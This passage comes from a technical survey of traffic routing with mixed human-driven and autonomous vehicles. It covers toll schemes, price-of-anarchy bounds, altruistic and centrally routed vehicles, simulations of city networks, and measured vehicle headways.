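With the tolls in place, every traveller at equilibrium is on a route with the lowest sum of time and toll. Switching everybody to the optimal routes while freezing delays and tolls cannot lower the total:

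$$\sum_e \bigl[c_e F_e + F^*_e(p_e x_e + q_e y_e)\bigr] \le \sum_e \bigl[c_e F^*_e + F^*_e(p_e x^*_e + q_e y^*_e)\bigr].$$

The two inner brackets are just the congestion part of the delay, $c_e - b_e$ on the left and $c^*_e - b_e$ on the right. After this substitution the terms $c_e F^*_e$ and $b_e F^*_e$ cancel, which leaves

$$\sum_e c_e F_e \le \sum_e c^*_e F^*_e .$$

The left side is the total delay at equilibrium and the right side is the lowest possible total, so they are equal. The same steps work for any number of origins, destinations and vehicle types. These steps don't use convexity, which mixed traffic lacks.

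In the earlier example of two parallel roads with $k=4$, half a unit of human drivers and one unit of autonomous vehicles choose between an upper road that always takes 1 and a lower road with delay $(4x+y)/3$. At the optimum, all the autonomous vehicles take the lower road and all the human drivers take the upper one. The tolls on the lower road are 4/3 for a human driver and 1/3 for an autonomous vehicle. Human drivers therefore pay nothing, while autonomous vehicles pay 1/3 and travel for 1/3. The total delay drops from 1.5 to 0.83.

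The transport scientist Stella Dafermos proposed the same tolls in 1973, but her proof requires total delay to be convex. For two vehicle types, *Pricing Traffic Networks with Mixed Vehicle Autonomy* extends the guarantee to polynomial delays of any degree, provided the asymmetry is uniform across roads. If the savings differ between roads and delays grow faster than linearly, the tolls still make the optimum an equilibrium, but worse equilibria may also exist.

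### Who pays

On any road, the tolls for human-driven and autonomous vehicles are proportional to the road space each type needs. If a human-driven car needs 2.4 times as much space as an autonomous one, its driver pays 2.4 times as much. Lazar and Pedarsani note that people who ride in autonomous vehicles may well be richer than those who drive themselves. The toll system also has to recognize each vehicle's type, which raises questions of privacy and cost.

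An earlier scheme by Lazar and colleagues for parallel roads goes further and keeps one type of vehicle off some roads. They prove that, if the two types need different amounts of space on all but at most one road, an optimal routing never mixes them on more than one road. They therefore charge each type a prohibitive toll on any road the optimal routing does not assign to it. Otherwise, the toll for either type is a constant minus the road's delay under the optimal routing, which makes travel time plus toll equal on every road in use.

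In their example, 2.625 units of human drivers and 2.5 units of autonomous vehicles choose between a motorway, a city street and a residential street. At the worst equilibrium, human drivers fill the motorway, autonomous vehicles move slowly along the residential street, and every journey takes 5 units of time, for a total travel time of 25.6. The tolls reduce this total to 12.92 by reserving the motorway for autonomous vehicles and the residential street for human drivers, while both types share the city street.

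Human drivers lose access to the fastest road under this scheme, and their journeys are longer than those on the motorway. They still gain because, with the paper's constant, everybody's time plus toll falls from 5 to 3. A larger constant would raise all tolls without changing anybody's route, so the authority could instead take the whole gain.

### The same toll for everybody

Anonymous tolls avoid the question of who pays more, but they do much less. Lazar and Pedarsani propose a toll on each road equal to its optimal flow times the delay added by the vehicle type that adds least. With this toll the price of anarchy is at most

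$$\frac{4k^2}{3k+1}$$

for straight-line delays. Their proof reuses the merged network, in which one delay curve per road stands in for both types. The toll prices at least a share $1/k$ of the congestion on that curve, which lowers $\beta$ from 1/4 to $(k-1)/(4k)$ and the factor $1/(1-\beta)$ from 4/3 to $4k/(3k+1)$. Comparing the merged optimum with the real one costs another factor of $k$, just as it does without tolls.

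The result is modest. At $k=4$ the bound with tolls is 4.92, compared with 5.33 without them. At $k=2.4$ it is 2.81, which is worse than the 2.5 already proved for untolled traffic. The bound with tolls is smaller only for $k$ below 1.45 or above 2.8, and a smaller bound does not necessarily mean that tolls improve the actual worst case.

On the two parallel roads, this toll is 1/3 for everybody on the lower road. In the worst equilibrium, all the human drivers take the lower road and all the autonomous vehicles take the upper one, and the total is 1.33 instead of 1.5. The best single toll is 1/2, which lowers the total in the worst equilibrium to 1.31. Neither toll achieves most of the possible saving, because a toll low enough to let the autonomous vehicles onto the lower road also lets in some of the human drivers.

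The worst-case ratio is at least $k$ under any anonymous toll rule that sets a road's toll from its flows, optimal flows and delay coefficients, without regard to which vehicle type is human-driven and which is autonomous. On the two-sided pair, with delays $kx+y$ and $x+ky$, at the optimum each road carries one unit of the vehicle type that needs less room there. The two roads are identical apart from the labels "human" and "autonomous", so any such rule charges the same toll on both. Equal tolls on parallel roads change nobody's choice, so the ratio stays at $k$. The toll in the $4k^2/(3k+1)$ bound is a rule of this kind.

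An authority could still break the tie by hand and charge more on one of the two roads. Lazar and colleagues calculate that the best such toll leaves a worst total of

$$\frac{7k+3}{4} - \frac{1}{k+1},$$

which is 7.55 at $k=4$, compared with 8 without a toll and 2 at the optimum. The toll also does damage at the other end. Without it the optimum was itself an equilibrium, whereas with it the best equilibrium has a total of 3.35.

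In that network a single toll fails to rule out the bad equilibria. In other cases, no anonymous toll even makes the optimum an equilibrium. *Pricing Traffic Networks with Mixed Vehicle Autonomy* gives an example with four roads, two destinations and a uniform $k$ of 3. The lowest total that anonymous tolls can reach there, even in the best equilibrium, is 195.6, about 1 per cent above the optimum of 193.5.

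### An arbitrarily small difference

On parallel roads, the answer changes sharply if tolls can differ even slightly between vehicle types. Lazar and Pedarsani prove that there is an optimal routing in which no two vehicle types share more than one road. They set each road's toll to a constant minus its delay in that routing. A vehicle type that the routing keeps off a road pays an arbitrarily small surcharge $\varepsilon$ there, and a road that the routing leaves empty gets a prohibitive toll. If delays are straight-line functions that rise with every type of vehicle, this routing is the only equilibrium.

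The two-sided pair shows why such a small toll is enough, since drivers in the bad arrangement are indifferent between the two roads. With a surcharge of 0.01 for human drivers on the first road and for autonomous vehicles on the second, both types save 0.01 by switching. As they switch, the delays on both roads decrease together, so the incentive remains until the two types have completely traded roads.

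This answers much of the fairness objection, since travel time plus toll is the same for everyone, whatever they drive. Lazar and Pedarsani suggest that random gifts to one type of vehicle, or public appeals, might replace the small difference in tolls. Their proof covers only parallel roads and assumes that drivers respond to a saving of any size, but a surcharge too small to notice would not change anyone's route.

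### Tolls that follow the traffic

All the tolls so far are fixed amounts, which the authority calculates from the optimal routing. A variable marginal-cost toll changes with the traffic. It equals the number of vehicles on the road times the delay that one more vehicle of the payer's type adds to each of them. The authority can set it from the current state of each road, without forecasting demand. If all vehicles are of one type and the total delay is convex, this toll always leads to the optimal routing.

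In mixed traffic it can get stuck. Lazar and Pedarsani prove that the price of anarchy with variable tolls can be as high as

$$\frac{k}{2\sqrt{k}-1}$$

or higher. That is 1.14 at $k=2.4$ and 4/3 at $k=4$, and it grows without limit.

Two roads with delays $4x+y+6$ and $8x+2y$ reach the value for $k=4$. Suppose two units of autonomous vehicles take the first road and one unit of human drivers takes the second. Every journey takes 8, for a total of 24. The variable toll on either road is 8 for a human driver and 2 for an autonomous vehicle, so nobody can gain by switching. If the two groups swap roads, each human driver's journey takes 10 and each autonomous vehicle's takes 4, for a total of 18.

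Moving a few human drivers alone to the other road would raise total delay, as would moving a few autonomous vehicles alone. Total delay falls only if both groups move at once, in opposite directions. The toll prices each move separately, so it does not account for the gain from the exchange. This could not happen if total delay were convex.

The bad routing in this example is fragile because if a few human drivers and autonomous vehicles happened to swap roads in the right proportions, more of both would have a reason to follow. If the delays are changed slightly to $4x+y+5.4$ and $7.6x+1.9y$, any small group that switches ends up worse off, and the ratio is still 1.32. Fixed tolls would correct the routing in both cases. In the first case, a human driver would pay 16 on the second road and 4 on the first, because the tolls are based on the optimal routing, not the present one.

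### Routing the autonomous vehicles directly

A company or public authority that controls the autonomous vehicles could also send some of them along slower routes to benefit everyone else. In Stackelberg routing, the controller routes its vehicles first, and the human drivers then reach a selfish equilibrium given those routes.

Kolarich and Mehr analyze a simple rule of this kind called SCALE. The planner computes the optimal total flow $F^*_e$ on every road and assigns autonomous vehicles to a fraction $\alpha$ of it, where $\alpha$ is the share of vehicles that are autonomous, assumed to be the same for every journey. The rule uses only the total flow, even if the optimum would put only one type of vehicle on a road.

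The human drivers, with flows $t_e$, are on their fastest routes, so at the present delays they could not gain by following the remaining fraction $1-\alpha$ of the optimal flows:

$$\sum_e c_e t_e \le \sum_e c_e (1-\alpha) F^*_e .$$

Adding the delay of the autonomous vehicles, $\sum_e c_e \alpha F^*_e$, to both sides gives $C \le \sum_e c_e F^*_e$, the same starting point as for selfish traffic. The planner's contribution is that no road can now carry less than $\alpha$ times its optimal flow, which limits how far the equilibrium can stray. For straight-line delays and autonomous vehicles that never need more room than human-driven ones, Kolarich and Mehr obtain a bound in several pieces. In the middle range of shares it is simply

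$$k - \alpha(k-1).$$

With $k=2.5$ and half of the vehicles autonomous, the bound is 1.75, compared with 2.67 if everyone is selfish.

| Autonomous share | Bound at $k=2.5$ | Bound at $k=4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.67 | none |
| 20% | 2.20 | 4.54 |
| 50% | 1.75 | 2.50 |
| 80% | 1.31 | 1.60 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

These guarantees are for the worst network, so the improvement on a given network may be small. On the two parallel roads with $k=4$, two thirds of the vehicles are autonomous and the bound is 2. SCALE sends two thirds of the autonomous vehicles down the lower road and the rest along the upper one. All the human drivers still take the lower road, where the delay is 0.89, and the total delay is 1.37 instead of 1.5. The best assignment of the autonomous vehicles gives 1.31, because the lower road is faster for human drivers however the planner routes the autonomous vehicles. Tolls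 can keep human drivers off the lower road and reduce the total to 0.83.

Riders may refuse to take a slower route to benefit strangers, so *Incentivizing Efficient Equilibria in Traffic Networks with Mixed Autonomy* uses prices instead of assigning routes. A ride service offers each customer several routes in autonomous vehicles, some slow and cheap, others fast and expensive, while human drivers take the quickest route. An algorithm first learns how customers weigh time against money, and the service then chooses the prices that best serve a social goal such as low delay.

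### Altruistic vehicles

No central planner is necessary if each autonomous vehicle takes the route on which it adds the least to total travel time. *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents* studies this case for vehicles that all take up the same amount of road space. Delay in its model depends only on total flow, so the results do not include any benefit from shorter headways.

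Under that assumption, an equilibrium always exists if the delay functions are smooth and never decrease. If every road has a delay of the form $a f^n + b$, with the same power $n$, the total flow on each road and the total delay are unique. With convex delays, a central controller that routes the whole fleet while human drivers choose their own routes reaches the same equilibria.

Altruistic vehicles never raise total delay on parallel roads, or on several sets of parallel roads joined end to end, but on other networks the first few can raise it. They make no difference if every route has the same free-flow time. An altruistic vehicle is routed using a cost of $(n+1)af^n + b$ on each road, while a selfish driver uses $af^n + b$, so if the constant parts add up to the same amount on all routes, both rank the routes alike.

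The paper's simulation uses Braess's network with an extra direct road from start to finish. Total delay falls as the altruistic share of vehicles grows, though it stays constant over some ranges. Calculated from the delays given, the total is 12.56 with only human drivers and 11.81 with only altruists, a drop of 6 per cent. When the direct road has a delay of $18.3 + f$ instead, the total first rises by about 0.1 per cent, until about 5 per cent of the vehicles are altruistic.

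With shorter headways, altruistic autonomous vehicles can restore the optimum by themselves in some networks but not in others. They do so on the two-sided pair with $k=4$. In the bad arrangement, each autonomous vehicle adds 4 to the others' delay on its own road but would add only 1 on the other road. The autonomous vehicles therefore switch roads, the human drivers move to the emptier road because its delay is lower, and total delay falls from 8 to 2. On the two parallel roads of the one-sided example, altruistic vehicles achieve only 1.31, which is also the best a planner could do.

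Wang, He and Li (2026), in *When Altruism Meets Autonomy*, find the flat stretches in a much smaller setting, a section of motorway where an entrance lies just before an exit. Drivers going straight on in the lane next to the ramps can stay there, among the merging cars, or move over to the next lane. Too few stay. The researchers calculate the cost of each choice with a formula that they fitted to 415 runs of the SUMO simulator and checked on 320 more. The cost depends on how many vehicles make each choice, not on their type, so this model also has no shorter headways.

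A central controller now keeps some autonomous vehicles in the lane. At first total delay does not improve, because one more human driver moves over for every autonomous vehicle that stays. Once no human drivers are left to move, total delay falls as the autonomous share rises, until enough vehicles stay in the lane. Total delay then stays at the optimum. In the example, it starts to fall at an autonomous share of about 60 per cent and reaches the optimum at about 70 per cent.

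The first threshold has the same formula as the fraction of selfish drivers who would have stayed anyway, so autonomous vehicles have no effect until they outnumber these drivers. The share counts only vehicles in that lane that are going straight.

If drivers and autonomous vehicles vary in how much weight they give to others, total delay has several plateaus. In one simulation with mixed preferences, the improvement came later, as the share rose from about 75 to 80 per cent. In Wang and colleagues' theorem, delay falls gradually between one plateau and the next, although they describe it as falling only at critical thresholds. Their cost formula suits free-flowing traffic and does not cover queues.

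### Headways as a steering tool

Autonomous vehicles could also influence other drivers' routes by varying their headways from moment to moment, as *Learning to Influence Vehicles' Routing in Mixed-Autonomy Networks* (2023) proposes. Drivers are attracted to roads with shorter headways and discouraged from using roads with longer ones. A control policy, trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error in simulation), adjusts the headways as traffic changes and drivers revise their route choices. In the paper's experiments, the policy reduced the inefficiency of selfish routing.

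Braess's network is a simple example of how this can work. With only autonomous vehicles and a connecting road of delay $10+a$, every trip takes 92 and the total is 552. If the vehicles deliberately take up ten times as much room on the connecting road, its delay becomes $10+10a$, fewer of them use it, and every trip gets faster, which lowers the total to 521. A toll of 13 on that road would lower the total further, to 498, because it deters drivers without slowing anyone who pays. But headway control needs no payments, and it can influence human drivers who would never accept instructions.

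### What each scheme must know

The schemes differ a good deal in the information they need. The table lists each scheme's requirements and its worst total delay on the two parallel roads with $k=4$, where the optimum is 0.83.

| Scheme | What it must know | Total delay |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | nothing | 1.50 |
| Fixed tolls by vehicle type | optimal flows, and so every delay function and the demand of each type; the type of each vehicle | 0.83 |
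| Variable tolls by vehicle type | the present flow and delay function of each road; the type of each vehicle | 0.83 |
| Best single toll | delay functions and the demand of each type | 1.31 |
| SCALE | optimal total flows and the autonomous share; control of the vehicles | 1.37 |
| Altruistic vehicles | the present flow and delay function of each road | 1.31 |

Finding the optimal flows is itself hard, because the total delay is not convex.

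Fixed tolls can be worse than none if they are based on wrong information about demand. Suppose the authority sets the tolls for the usual mix, and one day all the autonomous vehicles are off the road. Without a toll, the remaining half unit of human drivers would use the lower road, for a total of 0.33. The toll of 4/3 keeps them all on the upper road, and the total is 0.50. A variable toll would adjust to the lighter traffic and give the best total, 0.31.

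Smaller errors in a toll can do little harm. In the three-road example, Lazar and colleagues print a motorway toll of 1.33, which corresponds to a delay of 1.67. But their total of 12.92 fits a delay of 2.15 instead, which makes the correct toll 0.85. Charging the printed toll would give a total of about 13.1, 1.3 per cent above the optimum.

The assumption that everyone values time equally matters for the same reason. On the two parallel roads, human drivers who value their time at more than twice the assumed rate would still pay the 4/3 toll to use the lower road.

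SCALE gives a lower total here if the planner wrongly believes that autonomous vehicles need as much room as human-driven ones. The planner then calculates a much smaller optimal flow for the lower road and sends only a quarter of a unit of autonomous vehicles there. This happens to be the best possible assignment, and the total is 1.31. With the correct headways, SCALE gives 1.37.

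## Computer calculations for whole cities

The proved limits on the price of anarchy are set by the worst network in a class, which may not resemble any real road system. For a particular network, a computer can calculate the ratio directly from that network's equilibrium and optimum. Researchers have done this for human drivers on several city road maps, but for mixed traffic most have calculated only the equilibrium.

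### How a computer finds the two totals

With human drivers only, the equilibrium flows minimize the potential function

$$\sum_e \int_0^{f_e} c_e(s)\,ds ,$$

and the optimal flows minimize the total delay, $\sum_e f_e\,c_e(f_e)$. Both are convex for BPR delays, so a search that keeps moving downhill ends at the true minimum. One program can solve both problems, because the optimum is the equilibrium that would arise if each road's delay were $c_e + f_e c_e'$. With the typical BPR coefficients, this means replacing 0.15 with 0.75.

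A typical program starts from a guess, calculates the travel time on every road, finds the fastest route for each pair of places and moves some of the traffic onto it. It repeats these steps until almost nobody could save time by switching. In *Regularity of the Price of Anarchy in Routing Games*, Wang, Shao and Wu (2026) solved both problems for Sioux Falls, a standard test network with 24 junctions, 76 one-way roads and 528 pairs of origins and destinations, with a relative error below one part in a trillion. For human drivers, then, the calculation is reliable, and any doubts concern the roads, delay functions and trips used as inputs.

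### Boston, London and New York

Youn, Jeong and Gastner (2007), in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, used Google Maps to find the lengths and numbers of lanes of the main roads in three cities. They assumed a speed limit of 35 miles per hour everywhere and a capacity of 2,000 vehicles per hour per lane. In each city, they sent all traffic from one starting point to one destination and calculated the price of anarchy for many volumes of traffic. They also removed each road from the model in turn to look for Braess's paradox.

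| City | Junctions | Roads | Trip | Highest ratio | Roads whose closure cuts delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 88 | 246 | Harvard Square to Boston Common | 1.30 | 6 |
| London | 82 | 217 | Borough to Farringdon | 1.24 | 7 |
| New York | 125 | 319 | Washington Market Park to Queens Midtown Tunnel | 1.28 | 12 |

In Boston the price of anarchy peaks at 10,000 vehicles an hour. Drivers then spend 30 per cent more time on the road than they need to, and this extra time makes up 23 per cent of their journey time.

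These figures are far below the proved limit of about 3.5 for the steep delay function that Youn and colleagues used, $1 + 0.2$ times the tenth power of flow over capacity. Even so, the figures probably overstate the loss on an ordinary day. They are the highest values across all traffic volumes, and the model has no other traffic on the roads, although 10,000 vehicles an hour would fill five lanes. Other starting points and destinations gave qualitatively similar results.

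### Estimates from measured traffic

Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues (2016), in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, started instead from traffic data: the average speed on more than 13,000 road segments in eastern Massachusetts for every minute of 2012. They converted the speeds into flows, used the flows to estimate how many vehicles travelled between each pair of places, and then looked for the delay function for which the observed flows were closest to a selfish equilibrium. On a test network for Anaheim, this method closely recovered the known delay function. Finally, they adjusted the trip numbers to fit the flows and computed the social optimum.

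For the evening peak in April 2012, the average ratio was about 1.5 on each of three highway networks, with 8, 22 and 74 junctions. On the 22-junction network, the daily values ranged from nearly 1 to more than 2.2.

An average of 1.5 is high, and part of it is probably not caused by selfish routing. The numerator comes from observed flows, while the denominator comes from a computed routing of estimated trips. If the estimate misses some trips, the optimum looks better than it is. The weekend results suggest a problem of this kind. On Sunday 15 April there was almost no congestion, so selfish drivers would already have been on the best routes, and a planner could have saved almost nothing. Yet Zhang and colleagues report that optimal routing lowers travel costs in most zones, and more consistently at weekends than on weekdays. Either many drivers did not take the fastest route, or the computed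 trips differ from the real ones. Zhang and colleagues warn of unavoidable inaccuracies in the data and the modelling.

In Singapore, thousands of schoolchildren carried sensors that logged their location every 13 seconds. Monnot, Benita and Piliouras (2017), in *How bad is selfish routing in practice?*, divided the duration of their morning trips by Google Directions' times for the same journeys. The ratio was between 1.11 and 1.22 for all trips, about 1 for public transport, and between 1.40 and 1.94 for cars. The lower value for cars is based on Google's slowest times for the journey, and the higher one on its times in light traffic.

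Only the higher value, which divides by light-traffic times, is a clear upper bound on the price of anarchy, because no planner can make a trip faster than it would be on an empty road. The lower value is harder to interpret. At a selfish equilibrium, drivers take the fastest route, so their times should roughly match Google's for the same hour. Trips that last 1.4 times as long as Google's slowest estimate must include something else, such as detours, stops or time that sensors recorded after arrival.

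*Routing Games in the Wild* (2017), a later paper by the same three researchers, keeps only the upper limit, which is now 1.34 for all trips, 1.86 for cars and 1.18 for public transport. The public transport figure probably rose because the ideal trip no longer includes waiting at stops. Monnot and colleagues explain that they did not estimate the optimum itself because they would need to know the number of trips between all pairs of places and a delay function for every road, and then solve the resulting optimization problem. The limit for cars rules out the most extreme values, but it is compatible with a price of anarchy of 1.05 as well as 1.5.

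Newer work has changed what the ratio measures. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (2025) uses a simplified map of Zurich with 188 junctions, 525 roads and 14,178 trips. Its ratio depends on the toll per kilometre and on the assumption about how to compare the preferences of different groups of users. The toll at which inefficiency is greatest also depends on this assumption, so the ratio is not directly comparable with a ratio of hours.

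### How the ratio changes with demand

A city's price of anarchy depends on how much traffic it has. Suppose $r$ units of traffic use Pigou's two roads. Up to $r = 1/2$, both selfish drivers and the planner put everybody on the lower road, so the ratio is 1. It rises to 1.125 at $r = 3/4$ and reaches 4/3 at $r = 1$. Then it falls, to 1.14 at $r = 2$ and 1.03 at $r = 10$, because the planner can shorten the trips of only half a unit of traffic, and the rest has to use the upper road.

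A change of scale explains the same pattern on larger networks. Suppose that every road has a delay of the form $b_e + a_e f^n$, with the same power $n$. The optimal flows $x_e$ are an equilibrium for the delays $b_e + (n+1)a_e x_e^n$. Substituting $f_e = (n+1)^{1/n} x_e$ turns these into

$$b_e + a_e f_e^n ,$$

which is the drivers' own delay at flow $f_e$. The optimum therefore divides traffic between routes exactly as selfish drivers would if there were $(n+1)^{1/n}$ times as many of them. That factor is 2 for straight-line delays and about 1.5 for degree 4.

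The ratio exceeds 1 only where drivers would spread out differently if traffic were 1.5 times as heavy. In very light traffic, they all take the route that is shortest on empty roads, and would still take it if traffic were a little heavier. In very heavy traffic, free-flow times hardly matter, and the share of drivers on each route settles at a fixed value. The ratio tends to 1 in both cases. It peaks in between, where congestion roughly doubles a trip's free-flow time. Youn and colleagues used this rule to predict roughly where the peak would be on randomly generated networks.

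The heavy-traffic result requires delay functions that grow roughly like a power of flow. *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) constructs a network of parallel roads with other delay functions, on which the ratio stays above 1 at every volume of traffic, oscillating between two values. According to *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2019), the ratio in Boston, London and New York is 1 in light traffic, oscillates in the middle range and returns to 1 in heavy traffic.

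The oscillations come from routes that drivers start or stop using. On the Sioux Falls network with delays that rise linearly with traffic, Wang, Shao and Wu scaled all trips up together and found 247 levels of demand at which the set of routes in use at equilibrium changes. At the optimum, each of these changes happens at exactly half the demand, as the factor of 2 implies. When Wang, Shao and Wu added trips between only one pair of junctions, two of the kinks in the ratio occurred because drivers travelling between other pairs changed routes.

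Demand can matter more than the layout. With the demands in the earlier example, the best total on Fisk's three-road network is 10,589, so the ratio for human drivers is only 1.008. Wang, Shao and Wu show that with 30 units of traffic from A to B, 30 from B to C and 15 from A to C, the ratio on the same roads is 1.2. The ratio is exactly 1 if there is little traffic, or if the first two flows are so large that nobody goes from A to C through B.

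Traffic can be bad even when the ratio is near 1. Monnot and colleagues point out that on Pigou's roads, with enough cars, almost everybody ends up on the slow road whether drivers choose their own routes or a planner assigns them. The planner cannot relieve that kind of congestion, so the ratio does not measure it.

All these calculations also assume that the planner knows the demand. *Modeling Network Congestion under Demand Uncertainty Using Wardrop Principles* (2026) finds that when demand is uncertain, selfish routing can lead to less worst-case congestion than the system optimum. The price of anarchy cannot show this because it is never below 1.

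### Shorter headways act like lighter traffic

The curves for human drivers also give a lower bound on the price of anarchy in mixed traffic. In the any-leader model with a uniform $k$ and the same autonomous share on every journey, each autonomous vehicle counts as $1/k$ of a human-driven car, so $r$ vehicles cause the same delays as a smaller number $q$ of human-driven cars. Their total travel time at equilibrium is $r/q$ times that of the $q$ cars. A planner who keeps the same mix on every road can reach $r/q$ times the lowest total for the $q$ cars, and one who also sorts vehicles by type may do better. The price of anarchy in the mixed traffic is therefore at least that of the $q$ cars, and the two are equal when all vehicles are autonomous.

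In Youn and colleagues' model of Boston, all roads have the same speed limit, so a uniform $k$ is a natural assumption. With $k=2.4$ and half the vehicles autonomous, 14,100 vehicles an hour load the roads like 10,000 human-driven ones. The price of anarchy peaks at that volume, where it is at least 1.30. If humans drove all 14,100 vehicles, the volume would be past the peak and the price of anarchy would be lower, although every journey would take longer. A flow of 10,000 vehicles an hour, all autonomous, would load the roads like about 4,200 human-driven ones, which is below the peak, so the price of anarchy would be lower than with human drivers. Autonomous vehicles can therefore raise the price of anarchy in a heavily congested city and lower it in a moderately congested one, while shortening journeys in both.

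### Mixed traffic on test networks

Most published calculations for mixed traffic estimate how total delay changes with the share of autonomous vehicles. Bamdad Mehrabani, Erdmann and colleagues (2023), in *A Multiclass Simulation-Based Dynamic Traffic Assignment Model for Mixed Traffic Flow*, simulated traffic over time in SUMO. In the simulation, human drivers look for the fastest route, while autonomous vehicles choose the route that adds least to total travel time. Half of the autonomous vehicles can also change route on the way.

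One of their networks is random, with 100 junctions, 278 roads and 7,200 vehicles in an hour. The autonomous vehicles keep a time gap of 0.9 seconds instead of 1.0, stop closer to the car in front and accelerate harder. Total travel time falls steadily as the autonomous share rises, from 2,510 hours with human drivers only to 2,186 at 20 per cent and 1,497 at 100 per cent. The paper reports the full drop as 48.9 per cent, but its own totals give 40 per cent.

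A simulation of the Sioux Falls network used 36,000 vehicles and varied the autonomous share from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 20. Autonomous vehicles need about three quarters of the headway of human-driven ones, so $k$ is about 1.3. The largest reductions in total travel time were 10.1 per cent from better routing alone, 20.2 per cent from different driving alone and 27.2 per cent from both.

Bamdad Mehrabani and colleagues do not report a price of anarchy, but these reductions allow a rough estimate. The runs with better routing alone differ from the human-only run only in the vehicles' routes. If a routing exists with 10.1 per cent less delay than the selfish one, the price of anarchy for human drivers is at least $1/0.899$, or 1.11. If the other two best results both came at full automation, the ratio with shorter headways is at least $0.798/0.728$, or 1.10. These values are close to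 each other and far from the worst-case bounds, but they depend on how near the simulation came to an equilibrium, which is uncertain.

Shorter headways also speed up traffic in *MIXSim* (Haris and Roncoli, 2026), a model of a street grid with traffic lights. The model divides each street into short cells and moves traffic from cell to cell. The mix of vehicles in a cell determines how much traffic it can carry, and the mix at a junction determines how fast a queue clears during the green phase. Human drivers keep a time gap of 3.0 seconds and autonomous vehicles 0.9 seconds. At 30 km/h, with five metres of road for a stationary vehicle, a human-driven vehicle takes up 30 metres of lane and an autonomous one 12.5, so $k$ is 2.4. Total time in the network falls as the autonomous share rises from 0 to 100 per cent. The human gap is about twice the 1.4 seconds that Shladover and colleagues give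 for manual driving, and a shorter human gap would reduce the benefit. Haris and Roncoli treat routing as an input and do not compute an optimum.

Two other studies each cover only part of the problem. Mousavi, Yazdiani and Shafahi (2022), in *Stochastic Multi-class Traffic Assignment for Autonomous and Regular Vehicles*, put the any-leader capacity into the BPR formula and compute the equilibrium, but not the optimum, on Sioux Falls and the smaller Nguyen network. Houshmand, Wollenstein-Betech and Cassandras (2019), in *The Penetration Rate Effect of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, concentrate on routing. One controller directs all the automated vehicles on part of the eastern Massachusetts network, and human drivers respond selfishly. Travel costs fell for both groups, and even a small automated share eased congestion. This result is more encouraging than those from small networks, where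 the first altruistic vehicles make no difference or slightly raise total delay.

None of these mixed-traffic studies divides the equilibrium total by the optimal total for the same mixture of vehicles. Bamdad Mehrabani and colleagues count 16 earlier studies that solve equations and seven that use simulation. Only three of them combine selfish human drivers, autonomous vehicles routed for the common good, and an effect of automation on capacity. Worst-case theory for mixed traffic is therefore much more developed than calculations for actual cities.

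### Where the calculations can mislead

A program that looks for an equilibrium in mixed traffic stops at the first one it finds, which may not be the worst. On the earlier roads with delays $3x+y$ and $3x+2y$, a program could report any total from 22.5 to 30, depending on its starting point.

The search for the optimum has a similar weakness because total delay is no longer convex. On the earlier pair of identical roads with delay $3x + y$, a downhill search that starts at the even split stops there, because symmetry leaves it no slope to follow, and misses the better routing. Every equilibrium on these roads has the same total delay as the even split, so the computed ratio is 1 instead of the true 1.04.

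Both errors make the ratio too small, so a program that finds some equilibrium and some local optimum gives a lower bound on the price of anarchy. Running the program from many starting points can raise the bound but does not prove that it equals the true value.

If a simulation stops before it reaches equilibrium, the error can go either way. In the simulation by Bamdad Mehrabani and colleagues, every vehicle can choose a new route in each round based on the previous round's travel times. The probability that a vehicle keeps its old route rises from round to round and reaches 1 in round 10 on the random network and in round 50 on Sioux Falls. After that nobody switches, so total travel time would level off even if many drivers could still save time. Their measure of how much time drivers could still save was about twice as large with human drivers only as with full automation, so the runs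 they compare are not equally close to equilibrium. They acknowledge that nobody can prove convergence for a simulation of this kind.

Their autonomous vehicles also need to know how much delay one more vehicle adds to a road. The program estimates this from the last two rounds, as

$$c + f\,\frac{c - c'}{f - f'} ,$$

where $c$ and $f$ are the latest travel time and flow on the road, and $c'$ and $f'$ are those of the round before. If the flow barely changed, the fraction can be very large or even negative, and vehicles avoid or crowd onto the road for no good reason.

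The choice of routes is another source of error. Large networks have too many routes to list, so Mousavi and colleagues alternate between generating a few attractive ones for each journey and dividing traffic among them. The human drivers in their model also misjudge travel times at random, so some take slower routes. The total travel time in such a model therefore includes delays caused by poor information as well as by selfishness.

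All the city estimates based on road maps use static models, which treat traffic as a steady flow with no hard limit at capacity. With the delay function for Boston, a road at twice its capacity takes 206 times as long to drive as an empty one, whereas on a real road a queue would form. Models that follow traffic over time can represent such queues, but they lack the convexity and the proofs of the static model, even when all drivers are human.

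Most of these calculations also fix the number of vehicles. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Traffic Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Network with Capped Customer Waiting*, let a fixed number of travellers choose between driving themselves and hailing a ride from companies that run both human-driven and autonomous cars. The number of vehicles on the road can therefore vary. Each ride adds an empty trip to the pick-up point, and a company may send its autonomous cars along slower routes while a customer is on board. Calculating the price of anarchy for such a system would require specifying whether the planner controls only the routes or also the choice between driving and hailing a ride.

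## Measured headways and road capacity

The calculations for mixed traffic all assume a ratio of the road a human-driven vehicle needs to the road an autonomous one needs. Theorists usually set this ratio at about 2.5, and some expect platoons to triple capacity. In road tests, it is about 2 for cars that receive radio messages from the car in front. It is close to 1 for commercially available cruise control, and at low speeds automated cars can take up more road than human-driven ones.

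### Where the theory's figures come from

Lazar and colleagues wrote in 2017 that vehicles outside a platoon need about 2.5 times the headway of vehicles inside one, and that platoons could raise capacity up to threefold if every vehicle could join one. They cite their own capacity model and two other papers for the 2.5 figure. One of those papers, *Platoons of connected vehicles can double throughput in urban roads* (Lioris, Pedarsani and colleagues, 2015), is also their source for the threefold figure.

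Lioris and colleagues base their capacity estimates on one traffic light. Sensors at an intersection in Santa Clarita, California, recorded 12 cars entering from one lane during one green phase. The first five took 14.16 seconds, an average of 2.83 seconds each, or 1,272 cars an hour. The *Highway Capacity Manual*, the standard American reference, recommends 1,900. Lioris and colleagues then calculate the rate if all 12 cars crossed as a platoon at 45 miles per hour (20 metres per second) with a time headway of 0.75 seconds. The result is 4,800 cars an hour, 2.5 times the manual's figure and 3.8 times the observed one. A more cautious calculation, at 30 miles per hour with 40 feet (12 metres) of road per car, gives 3,960 cars an hour, about twice the manual's figure and three times the observed one.

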